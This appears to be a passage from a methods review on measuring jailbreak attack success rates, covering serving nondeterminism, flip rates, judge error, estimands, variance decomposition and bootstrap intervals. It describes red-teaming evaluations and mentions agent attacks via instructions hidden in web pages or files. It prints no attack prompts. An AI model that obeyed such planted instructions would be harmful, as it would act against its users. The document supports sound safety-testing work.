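In *The Instability of Safety*, Erik Larsen reports a mean flip rate of 7.8% at temperature zero, almost 50 times Kadadekar's corrected figure. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each request with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses. Greedy decoding doesn't use the seed, so at temperature zero the five seeds are five repeats of the same request. The flip rate ranged from 4.9% for Gemma 3 12B to 12.0% for Qwen 3 8B.

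Part of the gap comes from different definitions of a flip. Larsen counted a prompt as flipped if its five labels weren't all the same, while Kadadekar compared results under different conditions row by row. A prompt that succeeds half the time has a 50% chance of changing between two runs, but a 94% chance of giving mixed results in five. For a prompt that rarely changes, five runs are 2.5 times as likely as two to show a change. Larsen's 7.8% therefore corresponds to roughly 3% to 4% between two runs.

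Larsen also used three labels (refuse, partial and comply), whereas an ASR needs only two. With all temperatures pooled, the flip rate was 24.9%. It fell to 17.8% when partial answers counted as compliance and to 11.4% when they counted as refusals. If the flip rate at temperature zero fell by the same proportion, which Larsen did not test, the rate between two runs would be between 1.4% and 3%. This rough estimate overlaps with the upper part of Kadadekar's range for 15 models and with the 1.0% to 4.3% in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, but it is at least nine times Kadadekar's hand-checked 0.16%. No human checked Larsen's flips, so some of them may also be reworded refusals.

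Larsen's judge added noise of its own. For the comparison across models, Larsen used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, at its default temperature of 1.0. Larsen checked for judge noise by looking at prompts whose five greedy responses were identical to the last byte:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with five identical responses | 643 of 876 | 154 of 876 |
| Of these, prompts with mixed labels | 1 (0.2%) | 9 (5.8%) |
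| Flip rate over all prompts | 5.1% | 9.2% |

At least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips are therefore judge noise. The true number could be much higher, since a judge that gave inconsistent verdicts on 5.8% of all 876 prompts would produce about 51 mixed results even with no serving noise. Judge noise on identical texts explains almost none of Llama's 5.1% flip rate, which must have another cause.

The choice of prompts may be that cause. Larsen sorted the prompts into categories by keyword and counted 112 copyright requests, about an eighth of the set, while Kadadekar's three families of safety prompts include no separate copyright group. With all temperatures pooled, 89.3% of Larsen's copyright requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of 20 responses got the same label. None of the self-harm requests were unstable, but there were only 15. A model may have learned a clear rule about self-harm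 but not about reproducing song lyrics.

The serving stack differed too. Larsen used an old version of vLLM (0.6.3) on A100 processors with a batch size of 32, and larger models than those in Kadadekar's first study. Kadadekar's responses came from models in FP16, a 16-bit format that keeps more significant digits than bfloat16. Larsen does not include the format in the list of settings. Larsen thinks floating-point differences in batched vLLM probably caused the greedy responses to vary, but did not test this with deterministic kernels. The paper does not establish how much of the 7.8% comes from the server, the judge, the prompts or the counting method. Repeating the experiment with vLLM's batch-invariant mode and a judge at temperature zero would answer most of this.

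In Larsen's data, single greedy runs were more reliable than the flip rate suggests. For Llama 3.1 8B, with a different judge that ran at temperature zero, a single greedy run gave the same label as the majority of the five runs for 98.7% of prompts. When Llama's temperature was 1.0, the agreement was 90.3%. Larsen therefore recommends one sample per prompt for greedy decoding and more at higher temperatures.

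### Evidence from attack evaluations

The studies above count changed labels, mostly on plain harmful requests. Few studies report how much serving noise changes the ASR of an actual attack. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that covers the JailbreakBench test set, calls randomness from graphics processors "usually negligible" for models that run locally. For models on a hosted service, it puts the difference in ASR at 1 to 3 percentage points at most. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests, so that is a net change of one to three labels. The evaluations date from 2024, when responses were shorter and few targets were reasoning models.

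Chouldechova and colleagues found serving noise by accident. In one set of 49 repeated runs, they used a setting that always picks the top token, so each prompt should have succeeded either every time or never. Some prompts succeeded in only a fraction of the runs. They suspect the cause was how their software split the model across four graphics processors, but they did not isolate it. Their example shows that serving noise can occur even on private hardware with no other users.

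### Tests with longer outputs

Most research on longer outputs uses mathematics and programming tasks, where the final answer is easy to check. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) found that the same request could produce different code at temperature zero. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) gave five models eight multiple-choice tasks, ten times each, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed. On some tasks, the accuracy of the best and worst runs differed by 5 to 15 percentage points.

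Atil and colleagues measured how often repeated runs gave the same answer and how often they gave the same text. On questions about whether a path ends where it started, GPT-4o chose the same answer in all ten runs for 99.6% of questions, but its wording was identical for only 46%. On college mathematics, it chose the same answer in all ten runs for 50% of questions, and no question got identical wording in all ten. Answers tended to be less stable when outputs were longer. The models ran on commercial services, so the experiment can't establish whether batching or some other change in the service caused the variation. A local copy of Llama-3-8B, run without the usual serving optimizations, gave identical results every time.

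In the Detent experiments, Xin and colleagues isolated the effect of load. They sent the 1,319 grade-school math problems in GSM8K to the same SGLang server eight at a time, then 64 at a time, then all at once. The table shows how many problems had any change across the three loads.

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Text changed | 790 (60%) | 484 (37%) |
| Final answer changed | 33 (2.5%) | 16 (1.2%) |
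| Accuracy, lowest and highest | 93.71% and 94.01% | 94.62% and 94.92% |

For each model, the total number of correct answers changed by only four. In SGLang's deterministic mode, no text changed. Most of these problems are easy for both models, and a solution can reach the same answer through different steps. Results can change more on harder problems.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested such problems on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. It ran each model with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, which combined two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations in bfloat16, in percentage points. AIME'24 has 30 competition problems, and MATH500 has 500 problems.

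| Model | Reasoning model? | AIME'24 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Yes | 9.15 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Yes | 4.60 | 1.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 1.71 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | No | 1.92 | 0.94 |

The standard deviation of 9.15 points on AIME is large partly because each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points. Even so, deciding each answer by coin flip would give a standard deviation of 9.1 points, so this model's scores under greedy decoding were hardly more repeatable than chance. On MATH500, the responses to over 90% of the problems diverged between configurations, but the standard deviation of accuracy was only about 1 point, partly because MATH500 has many more problems to average over.

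These figures are a rough upper bound on serving noise from a single server, because Yuan and colleagues also changed the hardware. They say reasoning models vary more because the gap in probability between the top two tokens is often very small and because long outputs give early differences time to grow. They allowed reasoning models up to 32,768 output tokens and the others up to 2,048. Doing all arithmetic in 32-bit precision cut divergence to 2.2% of the Qwen-based reasoning model's MATH500 responses, but it doubles memory use and running time.

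Small differences can also grow when a model works as an agent, using tools over many steps. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, which ask for fixes to real software. They tested three models with two agent programs and two temperature settings per model, for a total of 60,000 attempts. At temperature zero, the standard deviation of the success rate was 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points, no lower than at the models' usual temperatures.

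A spread of 1 to 2 points over 500 tasks implies that 10% to 32% of tasks change outcome between two runs, by the formula given above for the ASR, f = 2n × (standard deviation)². Another measure from the same paper is consistent with this. For Devstral-2 with one of the agent programs at temperature zero, the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts was 24.9 points higher than the share solved in a single attempt, so at least 24.9% of the tasks must have been solved in some attempts and not in others.

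Bjarnason and colleagues traced one such case to a choice of words. Two runs of Qwen3-32B on the same task produced the same reasoning for 93 tokens, until one continued with a plan to "search for" a piece of code and the other with a plan to "check" the source. The first run looked in a single file and later put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task. Serving noise may not be the only source of variation, since tools can return different results or take different amounts of time. Devstral-2 also ran on a commercial service, though the two models that ran locally in vLLM varied about as much.

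### Which attack evaluations to expect noise in

The evidence suggests that serving noise is small for attacks with one prompt and one response. The table shows the flip rates above converted to standard deviations of the ASR. The last row is inferred from coding tasks rather than measured on attacks.

| Kind of test | Flip rate between two runs | Standard deviation, 100 prompts | Standard deviation, 500 prompts |
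|---|---|---|---|
| One response, flips checked by hand (Kadadekar) | 0.16% | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |
| One response, automated verdicts (*Refusing Everything Looks Safe*) | 1.0% to 4.3% | 0.7 to 1.5 points | 0.3 to 0.7 points |
| Agents, inferred from Bjarnason and colleagues | 10% to 32% | 2.2 to 4.0 points | 1.0 to 1.8 points |

Noise should be lowest where the model almost always refuses or almost always complies. Larsen found that within each model, prompts with higher compliance rates were less stable, though the models refused most prompts in that set and few prompts had compliance rates near 100%. A defense with an ASR of 2% leaves few prompts near the boundary between refusal and compliance, while one with an ASR of 40% on borderline requests may leave many.

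Response length alone probably matters less for attacks than for mathematics. A model usually shows within a sentence or two whether it will refuse, and *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* found that the typical pair of responses diverged only after 448 characters. By then, most responses are already either refusing or complying, and later differences affect the wording. This argument is weaker when the judge scores how useful the harmful answer is, because the whole response counts. It also fails for reasoning models, where the choice to refuse may come only after thousands of tokens of reasoning. If their refusals are as sensitive as their answers to competition problems, an ASR measured on them will vary more than the single-response rows suggest, though none of the studies here measured that.

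Attacks on agents are likely to vary the most between runs. If an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or file, the attack depends on whether the agent opens it and what the agent does afterwards. A different word in an early step can change what the agent does next, as with the two code searches. But when an attack succeeds or fails at the agent's first action, the runs have little time to diverge, so the coding figures may be too high for such attacks.

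How testers obtain their attack prompts also matters. A search that stops at the first success doesn't check whether the prompt works reliably, so it probably produces more borderline cases than a list of plain requests contains. Flips in such a set would not cancel, because every saved prompt succeeded once during the search. A second run can lose successes but not gain any, so the ASR should fall. Kadadekar's 55 candidates show how unstable a selected set can be: 22 labels flipped on one more test. Those candidates were selected for having flipped, which is a harsher filter than having succeeded once, so the rate for real attack prompts is probably lower.

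## What uncertainty an interval should cover

In the invented example of defense A, tested with 100 attack prompts, serving noise changes the ASR by about 1 percentage point from run to run. The usual formula for a proportion gives a standard error of 4.27 points for the same 24% result. Both figures are correct because they apply to different ways of repeating the measurement, so a tester has to decide what the ASR should estimate before computing an interval.

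### Three targets for one percentage

| Target | What changes when someone redoes the measurement | A question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| The ASR on these exact prompts, on this server | The server's state, and the sampling if the temperature is above zero | Did the update stop the 100 jailbreaks we know about? |
| The ASR on the wider population of such prompts | The prompts as well | How often do prompts of this kind succeed? |
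| The ASR of an attack method | The attack's search as well, so that it produces new prompts | How well does this attack work against the model? |

For defense A, the 95% interval runs from about 22% to 26% for the exact prompts and from 15.6% to 32.4% for the wider population.

Wang (2025) argues in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that a fixed set of questions is the right target only when those questions matter in themselves, as in a driving test with published questions or a famous unsolved problem. A list of known jailbreaks that a developer has promised to fix is a similar case. More often, people want to know how a model performs on tasks like the ones in the test. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (2024) gives this as the objective of benchmarking language models.

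*New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. The announcement introduces *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), which analyzes 22 models on three benchmarks. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual formula gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

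The opposite mistake is to publish an interval for the exact prompts tested and let readers apply it to the whole population of prompts. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that the intervals for several well-known benchmarks cover only the variation between reruns of the same tasks, and advised readers to treat them as lower bounds on the uncertainty. On the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, an agent benchmark with 89 tasks, the published intervals do not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. When Messing also accounted for the choice of tasks and agent software, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

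Rerunning an attack's search can add much more variation than the server does. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) tested an attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three random seeds. The attack scored 42%, 56% and 65% on one success metric, and between 92% and 98% on the other. A reader who saw only the 42% would judge the attack very differently from one who saw only the 65%, although the paper calls the variation on that metric "not substantial".

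An attack can also have several random stages, and a tester may rerun only some of them. *SALSA* (2026) trains a generator of suffixes, which are strings added to the end of a prompt, and then samples from it. The paper reports an ASR of 98.6% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points over five seeds, and states that only the sampling varied while the trained generator stayed the same. Retraining might produce a better or worse generator, and the 1.1 points don't include that variation.

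### When two rates estimate the same quantity

An estimand is the quantity a measurement is meant to estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues say careless use of attack success rates (ASRs) is like a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

Four things define the estimand of a jailbreak test: the criteria for success, the distribution of harmful requests the tester has in mind, the attacker's working conditions, and the rule for combining several attempts at one request. Comparing two attack success rates (ASRs) is justified if their estimands are comparable and each ASR validly measures its own estimand.

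Counting a request as a success if any attempt succeeds can, by itself, make an ordinary prompt look like a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B 160 requests from a published comparison of 17 jailbreaks, without using any attack. They sampled 50 responses per request at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The published comparison had reported 31% for the same unmodified requests with one response each, and 88% for its best jailbreak with about 50 attempts. The judges differed, so the 83% and the 88% are only roughly comparable, but most of the best jailbreak's apparent advantage may have come from the number of attempts.

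Validity fails if the judge makes different errors on different systems. Let α be the true success probability, TPR the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly labels as successes. Then

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true attack success rate (α) of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. If the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on one system, the expected measured ASR is 46%. If it has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the other, the expected measured ASR is 60%. More prompts would only narrow the intervals around these wrong values. The remedy is to measure the judge's error rates separately for each system and each attack.

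### Benchmark prompts are not a random sample

An interval for the wider population assumes that the prompts are a random sample from it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, supposes that the questions come from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population. But nobody has a list of all harmful requests to draw from, and people write or choose benchmark prompts by hand. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) makes the same point about ordinary benchmarks, whose examples are "potentially hand curated".

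An attack's success rate can depend a good deal on the source of the prompts. JailbreakBench combines newly written requests with others from older test sets, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* gives separate results for each source. Against the Vicuna model, an attack called PAIR succeeded on 58% of the new requests and 83% of those from AdvBench. PAIR would score 70.5% on a set with equal numbers from these two sources, and 78% on a set with four AdvBench requests for every new one. Other attacks were less sensitive to the source. GCG, for example, scored 80% on the new requests and 83% on those from AdvBench.

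Some prompts may not belong to the intended population. Chouldechova and colleagues found questions among the 160 requests above that no reasonable reading of a provider's policy would forbid, such as how the subscription model of adult websites works. They judged that answering one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly permitted.

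Despite these problems, the interval still shows roughly how much the ASR would change if the same people had assembled a different set of prompts in the same way. If they spread their choices evenly across hazard categories, the real variation is probably somewhat smaller than the formula implies. If they preferred dramatic requests that models have learned to refuse, the ASR is too low by an amount that no formula can estimate. Testers can describe how the prompts were chosen and report results for each source, so that readers can judge whether the set resembles the requests they care about.

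### Splitting the variance between prompts and repeats

Suppose prompt i succeeds in a share p_i of all runs. A tester draws n prompts at random and sends each one K times, with independent results. The variance of the ASR then follows in three steps:

1. For a given prompt, the average of its K labels varies around p_i with variance p_i(1 − p_i)/K.
2. The p_i also differ from prompt to prompt, with variance Var(p_i). For a prompt drawn at random, the two variances add up.
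3. The ASR is the average over n independent prompts, so its variance is the sum divided by n.

Var(ASR) = [Var(p_i) + mean of p_i(1 − p_i) / K] / n

Miller and Wang both use this decomposition, and Wang calls the two parts data noise and prediction noise. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) uses the same two-level model and points out that more prompts reduce both parts, while more repeats reduce only prediction noise.

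In defense A, 22 prompts always succeed, 74 always fail and 4 succeed half the time. The mean of p_i is 0.24 and the mean of its square is (22 + 4 × 0.25)/100 = 0.23, so

Var(p_i) = 0.23 − 0.24² = 0.1724

mean of p_i(1 − p_i) = 4 × 0.25 / 100 = 0.01

| Repeats per prompt (K) | Standard error for the wider population | Standard deviation on the fixed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.27 points | 1.00 point |
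| 2 | 4.21 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 4.18 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 4.16 | 0.32 |
| No limit | 4.15 | 0 |

Repeats quickly reduce the uncertainty in the ASR on these 100 prompts but barely improve the population estimate, whose standard error can't fall below 4.15 points. Sending 200 different prompts once each takes as many queries as sending 100 prompts twice, but gives a standard error of 3.02 points instead of 4.21.

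With a single run (K = 1), the two parts of the variance add up to m(1 − m), where m is the mean of p_i. The usual standard error for a proportion, √(m(1 − m)/n), therefore already includes serving noise if the noise affects each prompt independently, and a tester who reports it should not increase it to account for that noise. The formula does not cover noise shared by the whole run, because that noise does not average out over prompts.

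### How many repeats to make

Miller's rule is to increase K until the second part of the variance, divided by K, is much smaller than the first. In Miller's own example, the success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then Var(p_i) is 1/12 and the mean of p_i(1 − p_i) is 1/6, so repeats multiply the variance by

(1 + 2/K) / 3

Sampling two responses per prompt instead of one leaves two thirds of the variance, sampling four leaves half, and no number of responses leaves less than a third. With 100 prompts, going from one response per prompt to five would reduce the standard error from 5.0 to 3.4 percentage points. For defense A, where nearly all prompts either always succeed or always fail, sampling K responses per prompt multiplies the single-response variance by 0.945 + 0.055/K, so repeats can remove at most 5.5% of it.

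A flip rate is enough to tell which case is closer. For a flip rate f between two runs, the within-prompt variance is f/2, and the share of the variance that repeats can remove is

f / (2m(1 − m))

| Case | Flip rate f | Mean success rate m | Most that repeats can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadadekar's hand-checked rate for one response | 0.16% | 24% (assumed) | 0.4% |
| Defense A | 2% | 24% | 5.5% |
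| Agents, inferred from coding tasks | 10% to 32% | 50% (assumed) | 20% to 64% |
| Miller's even spread | 33% | 50% | 67% |

For single-response attacks at temperature zero, a few repeats are therefore useful for checking the server, but extra prompts narrow the interval more effectively. For agents, repeats can be worthwhile, especially if each new task takes a lot of work to build.

A flip rate is not a margin of error. *The Instability of Safety* recommends that results from single runs acknowledge an error rate of about 8%, which is its flip rate at temperature zero. Converted to a flip rate between two runs, this implies a standard deviation of only 1.2 to 1.4 points for the ASR on 100 prompts. The choice of prompts can contribute a standard deviation of up to 5 points, which the flip rate does not include.

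To estimate the two parts from data, a tester needs at least two responses per prompt. If prompt i succeeds c_i times out of K, the within-prompt variance is the average over all prompts of

c_i(K − c_i) / (K(K − 1))

The variance of the observed shares c_i/K is larger than Var(p_i) because each share still contains some within-prompt noise. Wang therefore subtracts the within-prompt variance divided by K. This correction matters when K is small, because adding prompts does not reduce the excess. It is only for estimating how much of the variance is between prompts and how much is within them. The standard error of the ASR should still include the remaining noise, because the published ASR contains it.

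Some testers instead compute the ASR of each complete run and take the standard deviation of those few numbers. Wang calls this a poor estimator. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, its variance estimates were about 500 times as variable as those from question-level results. The question-level method relies on prompts varying independently, so it misses anything that shifts results across a whole run.

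### Repeats are not extra prompts

A common shortcut is to put all responses into one pool. Suppose a tester sends the 100 prompts of defense A five times each and treats the 500 labels as independent:

√(0.24 × 0.76 / 500) = 1.91 points

For the wider population of prompts, the correct standard error is 4.18 points, which gives a 95% interval of 15.8% to 32.2%. Pooling all the runs as if they were independent gives 20.3% to 27.7%, which is too narrow. The pooled interval is also wrong for the exact prompts tested, where it is too wide because the standard deviation is only 0.45 points. With 100 repeats per prompt, pooling would give a standard error of 0.43 points for the population, but the correct figure can't fall below 4.15 points no matter how many times each prompt is repeated.

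Miller explains that the error comes from treating several answers to one question as independent draws from the population of questions. The simplest fix is to average the repeats for each prompt and compute the standard error from the 100 averages.

The same problem arises when a test set contains several versions of one request, such as a role-play and a translation. If the model refuses one version, it may be more likely to refuse the others. Miller treats each group of related questions as a cluster and uses the formula

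SE² = (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)

Here s_ic is the score of question i in cluster c, s̄ is the overall mean, and the two inner sums run over every pair of questions in the cluster, including each question paired with itself. If scores within a cluster are unrelated, the terms for different questions cancel on average and the result matches the ordinary standard error. If scores within a cluster always agree, each cluster counts as one observation.

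Clustering can make the standard error much larger. Miller's clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, and 1.88 times on MGSM, which translates the same math problems into several languages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) applies the same principle to safety tests, using six paraphrases of most questions but treating the question as the independent unit. A jailbreak test that applies ten attacks to 100 requests likewise has 100 independent units for this purpose, not 1,000.

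### Lower temperatures and deterministic servers

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the standard error, unless the tester wants to study the model at the lower temperature. A lower temperature makes repeated answers agree more often, but it can increase the variance between questions. For example, in a test where the model answers each question with one token, true or false, its chance of being right at temperature 1 might be spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12. At temperature zero the model always gives the likelier answer, so every chance above one half becomes 1, every chance below it becomes 0, and the variance between questions rises to 1/4.

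With a single answer per question, the total variance is 1/4 at both temperatures. Repeated answers can reduce it to nearly 1/12 at temperature 1 but have no effect at temperature zero, where the smallest possible variance is therefore three times as large. Wang saw a similar shift in real results on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise in comparisons between models came from the answers at a temperature of 0.8 and from the questions at 0.2, but the total was about the same.

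Changing the temperature can also change the quantity being measured. If the chances in Miller's example range from 1/3 to 1 instead, the average score is 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature zero. The effect is harder to predict for longer outputs, because choosing the most likely token at each step may not lead to the most likely outcome.

Batch-invariant serving does the same to serving noise. If two of defense A's four unstable prompts became permanent successes and the other two permanent failures, the within-prompt variance would fall from 0.01 to 0 and Var(p_i) would rise from 0.1724 to 0.1824. The standard error for the population would still be 4.27 points, but repeats could no longer reduce it to 4.15. Wang may have observed an accidental case of this. Llama's outputs on vLLM were more deterministic than expected, probably because of faulty settings, and the noise from the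 choice of questions was higher than for other models.

The loss of 0.12 points is trivial, and a repeatable result makes it much easier to find bugs or check someone else's work. But the quantity being estimated for these exact prompts is now the result of one rounding path instead of the average over many server states. A standard deviation of zero between runs would not reflect the uncertainty from the choice of path or prompts.

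*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main goal of serving should be a reproducible distribution of outputs, with the same success rates across seeds, hardware and batches, rather than identical bits. It also claims that deterministic runs systematically underestimate rare but dangerous outputs. That is plausible when the attacker can try many times. A prompt that succeeds in 5% of sampled responses will probably fail under greedy decoding, yet it has a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts. Deterministic runs don't necessarily underestimate the success rate per response, though, since that rate barely moved across most of the sampling settings that Chouldechova and colleagues tried. Whether a deterministic run understates the risk depends largely on whether the tester wants the ASR per response or over many attempts.

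### Uncertainty from the choice of judge

Adding prompts reduces both parts of the variance above, but it can't reduce uncertainty about whether another reasonable judge would have given a different ASR. Messing extends the decomposition to include the judge and the wording of its instructions. In simplified form, with M judges,

Var(ASR) = (variance from prompts and repeats) / n + (variance between judges) / M

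Suppose, for illustration, that ASRs from different judges have a standard deviation of 3 points. Including this variation raises the standard error for defense A with one judge from 4.27 to 5.2 points. With 1,000 prompts of the same kind, the usual formula gives a standard error of 1.35 points, but including the variation between judges still gives 3.3. More prompts narrow the usual interval around one judge's result, so it is less likely to contain the average over judges. In Messing's test with judgments of chatbot answers, nominal 95% intervals based on one judge and one wording contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time at a sample size of 2,000.

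Messing also measured the effect on safety labels. Three judges labeled 141 responses that four models gave to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark published by MLCommons, which funded the work. Overall differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Across this test and one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. Using three judges and three wordings of their instructions cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Adding two more wordings and many more repeats cut it by only another 5%.

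These shares may not carry over to jailbreak tests. The estimate of how much judges vary is based on only three judges, and 94% of the AILuminate items were plainly safe. The repeats also judged the same responses each time, so the calculation did not include serving noise in the tested model. Messing notes that the corrected interval is too wide if the tester wants to know only what a fixed panel of judges would conclude. A tester who defines success by one named judge can leave out the variance between judges, but should state that the ASR is specific to that judge.

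Kaplan found instead that most of the noise came from the tested model, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would. The two findings are compatible because Kaplan used the same judge to score a model before and after further training and measured the change. A judge that is equally strict both times shifts both scores by the same amount, so its strictness doesn't affect the difference. Messing estimated the score itself, which does depend on how strict the judge is.

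## How to compute a bootstrap interval for an attack success rate

Once a tester has decided what the ASR should estimate, they can compute an interval with a formula or with the bootstrap, a simulation method Bradley Efron introduced in 1979. The bootstrap draws thousands of new data sets from the observed results and calculates the ASR on each, and the spread of those ASRs gives the interval. The method works only if it redraws whatever a new test would draw afresh, which may be prompts, groups of related prompts or responses.

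### The basic procedure

Suppose a tester has n unrelated prompts with K responses to each, and wants an interval for the wider population of prompts.

1. Average the K labels for each prompt. This leaves n numbers between 0 and 1. If K is 1, they are simply the labels.
2. Draw n of these numbers at random with replacement, so that some prompts turn up more than once and others not at all.
3. Average the n drawn numbers to get one resampled ASR.
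4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times.
5. Sort the resampled ASRs and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the limits of the 95% interval.

Statisticians call the result a percentile interval. The calculation doesn't query the model, so it takes a second or two.

In the invented example of defense A, 24 of 100 prompts succeeded in a single run. The bootstrap gives an interval of 16% to 33%, and the usual formula gives 15.6% to 32.4%. The bootstrap limits are whole percentages because every resampled ASR is a number of successes out of 100.

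Drawing more resamples locates the interval's two limits more precisely but adds no information about the model or the attack. With 200 resamples, about five lie beyond each limit, and the share of the distribution cut off at each end typically differs from the intended 2.5% by 1.1 percentage points. With 10,000 resamples, the typical difference is 0.16 points.

### Why resampling works

The tester wants to know how far the ASR on 100 prompts tends to fall from the true ASR, but has only one set of 100 prompts. The bootstrap treats that set as a population whose true ASR is exactly 24%, so the computer can measure how far the ASR of each new sample falls from 24%. If the 100 prompts resemble the wider population, the ASRs of samples from the wider population will fall similar distances from its true ASR. For defense A, the standard deviation of the resampled ASRs is √(0.24 × 0.76 / 100),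 or 4.27 points, the same as the standard error from the formula.

Resampling can't reveal a fault that all the prompts share. If the judge is too strict or the tester chose unusually easy requests, every resample has the same bias as the original data.

The percentile interval also assumes that the resampled ASRs spread evenly around the observed one, and that the spread would be the same if the true rate were a little higher or lower. Neither is quite true of percentages, especially near 0% and 100%. In 1987 Efron published a correction called BCa, for "bias-corrected and accelerated", which changes the percentiles in step 5 to

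lower: Φ(z₀ + (z₀ − 1.96) / (1 − a(z₀ − 1.96)))

upper: Φ(z₀ + (z₀ + 1.96) / (1 − a(z₀ + 1.96)))

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The bias correction z₀ is the value for which Φ(z₀) equals the share of resampled ASRs below the observed one, with ties counting as half. The acceleration a reflects how the standard error changes with the rate. To find it, the computer leaves out each prompt in turn and recalculates the ASR. If d_i is the average of these n ASRs minus the one without prompt i, then

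a = Σ d_i³ / (6 (Σ d_i²)^1.5)

When z₀ and a are both zero, the formulas return the ordinary 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. For defense A, z₀ and a are both about 0.02, so BCa uses the 3.2nd and 98.1st percentiles, and the interval is still 16% to 33%. The correction matters more at low rates. With 2 successes in 100, the percentile interval is 0% to 5%, and BCa raises the upper limit to 7%.

### Several versions of the same request

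When a test set has several versions of each request, the cluster bootstrap changes step 2 to draw whole requests, each with all its versions and all their responses. If some requests have more versions than others, the number of labels will vary between resamples, so step 3 should divide by the number of labels drawn in that resample.

With m versions of each request and a correlation of ρ between the labels of two versions, the standard error grows by a factor of

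√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 10 requests with 10 versions each and a correlation of 0.5 between versions of the same request, the standard error grows by a factor of √5.5, or 2.35. For an ASR of 24%, it rises from 4.27 points to 10.0, and the 100 prompts provide only as much information as about 18 independent ones.

If a test set has a fixed number of prompts in each hazard category, the computer should redraw prompts within each category, because another test of the same design would keep those numbers. Suppose half of defense A's 100 prompts came from a category with an ASR of 10% and half from one with an ASR of 38%. Redrawing within categories gives a standard error of 4.03 points, slightly less than the 4.27 from redrawing all 100 together, because the mix of categories no longer varies.

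### Several responses to the same prompt

Redrawing only the prompts, and keeping the K recorded responses for each, reproduces the variation a new test would have from both new prompts and new responses. This works because the prompt averages already differ partly due to the noise in their K responses. A two-level bootstrap, which also redraws K responses from the K recorded for each drawn prompt, adds most of the within-prompt noise a second time.

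The size of the error depends on how unstable the prompts are. In Miller's example, where success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, n times the correct variance at K = 5 is

1/12 + (1/6)/5 = 0.117

Redrawing the responses adds another (4/5) × (1/6)/5 = 0.027, which makes the variance 23% too large and the interval about 11% too wide. For defense A, where the outcome never changes for 96 of the 100 prompts, the same mistake adds less than 1% to the variance.

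The two-level bootstrap distorts the interval more when a prompt counts as a success if any of its K responses succeeds. Suppose a prompt succeeded once in 50 attempts. Drawing 50 responses with replacement from those 50 misses the single success 36% of the time, and the prompt then counts as a failure. The resampled ASRs therefore tend to fall below the observed one. Resampling only the prompts avoids this, because each prompt keeps its observed result.

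If the tester wants the ASR on these exact prompts, each resample should keep all n prompts and redraw only the responses to each. This requires at least two responses per prompt. With one, every resample is identical and the interval has no width. With only a few, the interval is too narrow, because a prompt's K responses vary less around their own average than around the prompt's true success rate. On average, the resampled variance is (K − 1)/K of the correct value.

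| Responses per prompt (K) | Variance, as a share of the correct value | Standard error too small by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 29% |
| 5 | 80% | 11% |
| 10 | 90% | 5% |

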